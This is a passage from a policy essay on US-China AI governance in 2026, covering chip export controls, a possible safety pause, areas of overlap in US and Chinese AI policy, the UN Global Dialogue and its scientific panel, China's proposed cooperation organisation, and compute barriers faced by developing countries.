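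Washington could keep the ban on its newest chips but offer Chinese companies licences to rent compute if China's government reported large training runs and let inspectors check some of them. The remote access rule already provides for case-by-case review, so the Commerce Department would not need a new law to try this. The Treasury would be well placed to propose it, since Bessent prepared the AI talks and his department helped write the rule.

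### Whether the United States can slow down only if China does

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a precautionary slowdown and warned that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead. People who share his concern offer a third argument for controls, which is that they would make an American pause safer.

Suppose the best Chinese laboratories are eight months behind and the American ones stop improving their models. If the Chinese continue at their usual speed, they catch up in eight months. If export controls cause a chip shortage that halves their speed, they need sixteen, so the United States can pause for twice as long before losing its lead.

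The sixteen months in this example are useful only if researchers use them to solve safety problems, and once they are over the United States needs either an agreement or a new lead. Lifland and colleagues' point about American restraint also affects the eight-month figure, because if Chinese companies learn partly from American models, an American pause slows them even without chip controls.

American companies have not waited for China either. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also scaled back development in September and wrote that "No amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness". Two companies with a lead can exercise some caution on their own, but it is unclear how long they would continue if the lead shrank.

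The US government does not seem to want the pause that the controls might make possible. Trump told reporters in September that "Whoever wins with AI wins". During Xi's visit, Trump wrote on social media that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is", which *The Business Times* took as a sign that he still opposed guardrails. Under a president with these views, export controls preserve an American lead, but they result in a slower and safer race only if the companies choose one.

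### Subjects that rivals can discuss

Rivals usually reach agreement first on subjects where they already want similar things. George Chen of The Asia Group, a Washington consultancy, told Ng that Trump and Xi might start with something "relatively easy" such as farm trade, because results there would build trust for harder matters like AI and chips. Talks on AI could likewise start with the easier subjects.

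To find the easier subjects systematically, Siddiqui and colleagues collected 44 American and Chinese documents in April 2024, including laws, policies, company white papers and papers announcing new models. Researchers fluent in English and Chinese read them line by line and tagged each relevant passage by the risk it described and the way of governing AI it favoured. Two of the researchers then independently rated the overlap between the countries on each subject as strong, moderate or weak, and settled disagreements by discussion.

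The overlap was at least moderate on every major risk except privacy, where it was weak. Subjects with strong or moderate overlap included reliability and transparency, which means telling users enough about how a system works. On transparency, for example, the American standards agency NIST regards information for users as a basis for accountability, and a Chinese safety standard requires developers to disclose certain facts about their models.

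The result for privacy is consistent with the dispute over labels on AI-generated media. American and Chinese rules can both call for a mark on a picture, but they differ much more on how easily officials should be able to trace the picture to a person.

Siddiqui and colleagues tried to avoid diplomatic language by choosing documents written for domestic readers, which makes the overlap more convincing. But similar wording does not show that the governments would accept a joint rule. The study used about twice as many Chinese documents as American ones, and one of the most important American documents was Biden's AI order, which Trump has since revoked. The researchers acknowledge this but argue that some American interests, such as taking part in standards bodies, have survived changes of president.

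Even where there is overlap, a subject is safe to discuss only if each side can do so without improving the other's models or weapons. Officials can compare their procedures for testing whether a model helps people make biological weapons, but exchanging the actual questions and answers may spread dangerous knowledge. Even the test results are sensitive, because they show a rival what a country's best models can do.

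By this standard, provenance is one of the easiest subjects. Learning how a C2PA record stores a generator's name gives a Chinese official no military advantage. Compute is harder. GCSP notes that a Chinese safety framework has a special tier for systems near 10²⁶ FLOP, about the same reference point as South Korea's law and close to a threshold in a draft American bill. The two governments could agree on a threshold without revealing anything, but to check compliance, each would have to show the other where its large clusters are. They would also have to revise the threshold regularly as algorithms improve.

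### The UN Global Dialogue

In July 2026 the United Nations held the first session of its Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva. The General Assembly had created the forum to carry out a 2024 commitment. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) call it the first international AI forum where all 193 member states met with companies, researchers and civil society, in their Brookings Institution briefing *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*.

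Six months of consultations before the session drew more than 1,500 written submissions. Only governments gave their top ranking to capacity-building, which means helping countries acquire the skills, equipment and institutions they need to use and govern AI. Most other groups ranked safety first. Transparency, accountability and human oversight also ranked high.

The split between capacity and safety is easy to exaggerate. A group that ranks a priority low may still support it, and the people who answer a UN consultation are not a random sample. The two priorities also overlap. Teaching a regulator in Jakarta to trace the owner of a cloud account, for example, builds local capacity and makes people elsewhere safer. The order still matters when money is short, because a government with no AI companies to regulate may reasonably prefer a hundred more engineers to one more safety inspector.

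The US took part in the UN talks at the working level. Katie Strickland, a senior adviser in the White House's science office, spoke in favour of adopting AI, economic growth and protecting liberty. By contrast, the US sent its president and treasury secretary to discuss AI with Xi. The administration evidently prefers to settle AI issues with one powerful rival rather than in a forum of 193 states.

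The session produced no rules on chips or compute. Tanner and colleagues summarise a later discussion in which participants were mostly positive about the session. More than one thought it gave Global South governments their first real chance to shape AI governance, though others found it abstract. The forum's future is uncertain because the General Assembly has so far authorised only one more session, in New York in May 2027.

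### The scientific panel's report

The dialogue had a preliminary report to work from, written by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The panel has 40 members from all five UN regions and is co-chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa. The report describes a dilemma for governments, which need scientific evidence to make good rules but may be too late to act once the evidence is clear.

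The panel's report estimates that the capacity of AI agents to carry out software tasks doubles every four to seven months, while reliable methods of controlling them lag behind. The dialogue's second session comes ten months after its first. In that time, capacity would grow by a factor of about 2.7 at the slower rate (2^(10 ÷ 7)) and about 5.7 at the faster rate (2^(10 ÷ 4)).

The panel also found that the United States has about 75 per cent of the capacity of the 500 largest AI supercomputers, China about 15 per cent, and the rest of the world the remaining 10 per cent. An agreement between the United States and China could therefore cover most of the world's large training runs, and a UN agreement without the United States would miss most of them. This concentration also explains why other governments might want more compute before they agree to rules on how to use it.

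The co-chairs decided not to recommend any policies because they thought recommendations would politicise the evidence. This probably makes the report easier for both the United States and China to accept. But it also means the panel takes no position on whether to spread computing power more widely first or restrict it first, which is the question that divides the member states.

### China's World AI Cooperation Organization

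Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization at a conference in Shanghai in July 2025. Xi promoted it later that year at the summit of Asia-Pacific leaders, where the United States skipped the leaders' sessions. At the 2026 conference, twenty-nine countries signed the agreement to establish the organisation. Its headquarters will probably be in Shanghai.

Chinese officials describe it as a platform for countries to work together on innovation. That sounds more like a development agency than the inspectorates that Belfield or MIRI have in mind. At the same conference, China's main economic planning agency published an action plan for cooperation in eight areas, including computing, open ecosystems and security. The week before, in Geneva, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology invited organisations around the world to pool their tools for testing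 models.

The United States had gathered a slightly larger group in June, when 34 other countries joined it in signing a statement on AI opportunity at the second Pax Silica summit. Both groups promise growth, and a developing country has little reason to choose if it can join both. Kazakhstan, for example, joined Pax Silica without giving up its trade with China.

China's weakness is that it has few chips to give away. Huawei's output is small compared with Nvidia's, and Chinese companies want Huawei's chips themselves. For now China can more easily offer training, testing tools and open-weight models, which anyone with a few chips can run. These are more useful to a country that wants to use AI in its hospitals than to one that wants to develop its own frontier models.

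### Why states without chips see barriers

Suppose an Indonesian university wants to train a model that works well in Javanese and Sundanese, using 10²⁴ FLOP. At 40 per cent of full speed, 325 H100s could do this in 90 days. At $30,000 each, the chips would cost about $10 million.

The university would first need an American licence, because the November rule listed Indonesia among five countries with a high risk of diversion. Under MIRI's proposed treaty, it would also have to put the chips in a facility that international inspectors could monitor, report the training run in advance and stay within the limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. People could still use the far larger models that American companies had already trained. To Indonesians, this looks like a rule that protects whoever trained large models first. Many developing countries have made the same complaint about the Nuclear Non-Proliferation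 Treaty since 1970, although that treaty at least promises them access to peaceful nuclear technology.

Not every threshold would have this effect. The EU's threshold is ten times the size of this run, and the revoked American one was a hundred times its size. Few universities or ministries will reach either level soon. The objection is strong against low thresholds and bans, but fairly weak against duties that apply only to the largest developers. However, regulators face pressure to lower their thresholds as algorithms improve, so a government that accepts a high threshold today may reasonably ask what it will be in five years.

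Identity checks on cloud customers can exclude people too. A provider can check a German company against an online register in minutes, but checking a company in a country with paper records might take weeks, and the provider may decide that a small customer isn't worth the effort. Stricter rules against money laundering had a similar effect in banking. Large banks closed many of the accounts they held for banks in the Caribbean, the Pacific and parts of Africa, because checking them cost more than the business was worth. A compute scheme could avoid much of this by applying only to very large orders, as Egan and Heim proposed.

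### What these states have been offered

UN Secretary-General António Guterres called in Geneva for "locked-in access" for developing countries. The ITU helped to launch an AI for Good Global Commission of about 44 members, including the presidents of Rwanda and other states and senior executives from Nvidia, Amazon and Microsoft. The commission's priority is the 2.2 billion people who are still offline. This is a sensible place to start, because they need electricity and an internet connection long before they need an AI chip, but it does little for the Indonesian university.

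Rented chips are the most practical offer for a project of that size. Running 325 chips around the clock for 90 days would take about 702,000 chip-hours. At $3 an hour, that would cost about $2.1 million, a fifth of the price of the chips. The American rule on remote access restricts large-scale rentals by companies from China and other embargoed countries, but an Indonesian university could still rent from a provider in Japan or the United States. A rich government could pay for such rentals as aid and have a regulator supervise the largest ones through the provider.

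Some governments would still refuse to rent chips, because the provider can switch them off. Supporters of compute oversight see this as an advantage of renting, but it gives a government that wants to run its tax office or courts on the system a reason to own the hardware. The UN panel defines the AI divide partly as a lack of influence over how the technology develops, and cheap rentals would not give Indonesia any say in who may switch off the chips or why. Belfield's proposal goes further by offering members access to the chips themselves in return for certified regulation. But the United States and its allies would have to keep that promise even when a member displeased them on another matter, and current US licensing rules contain no such guarantee.
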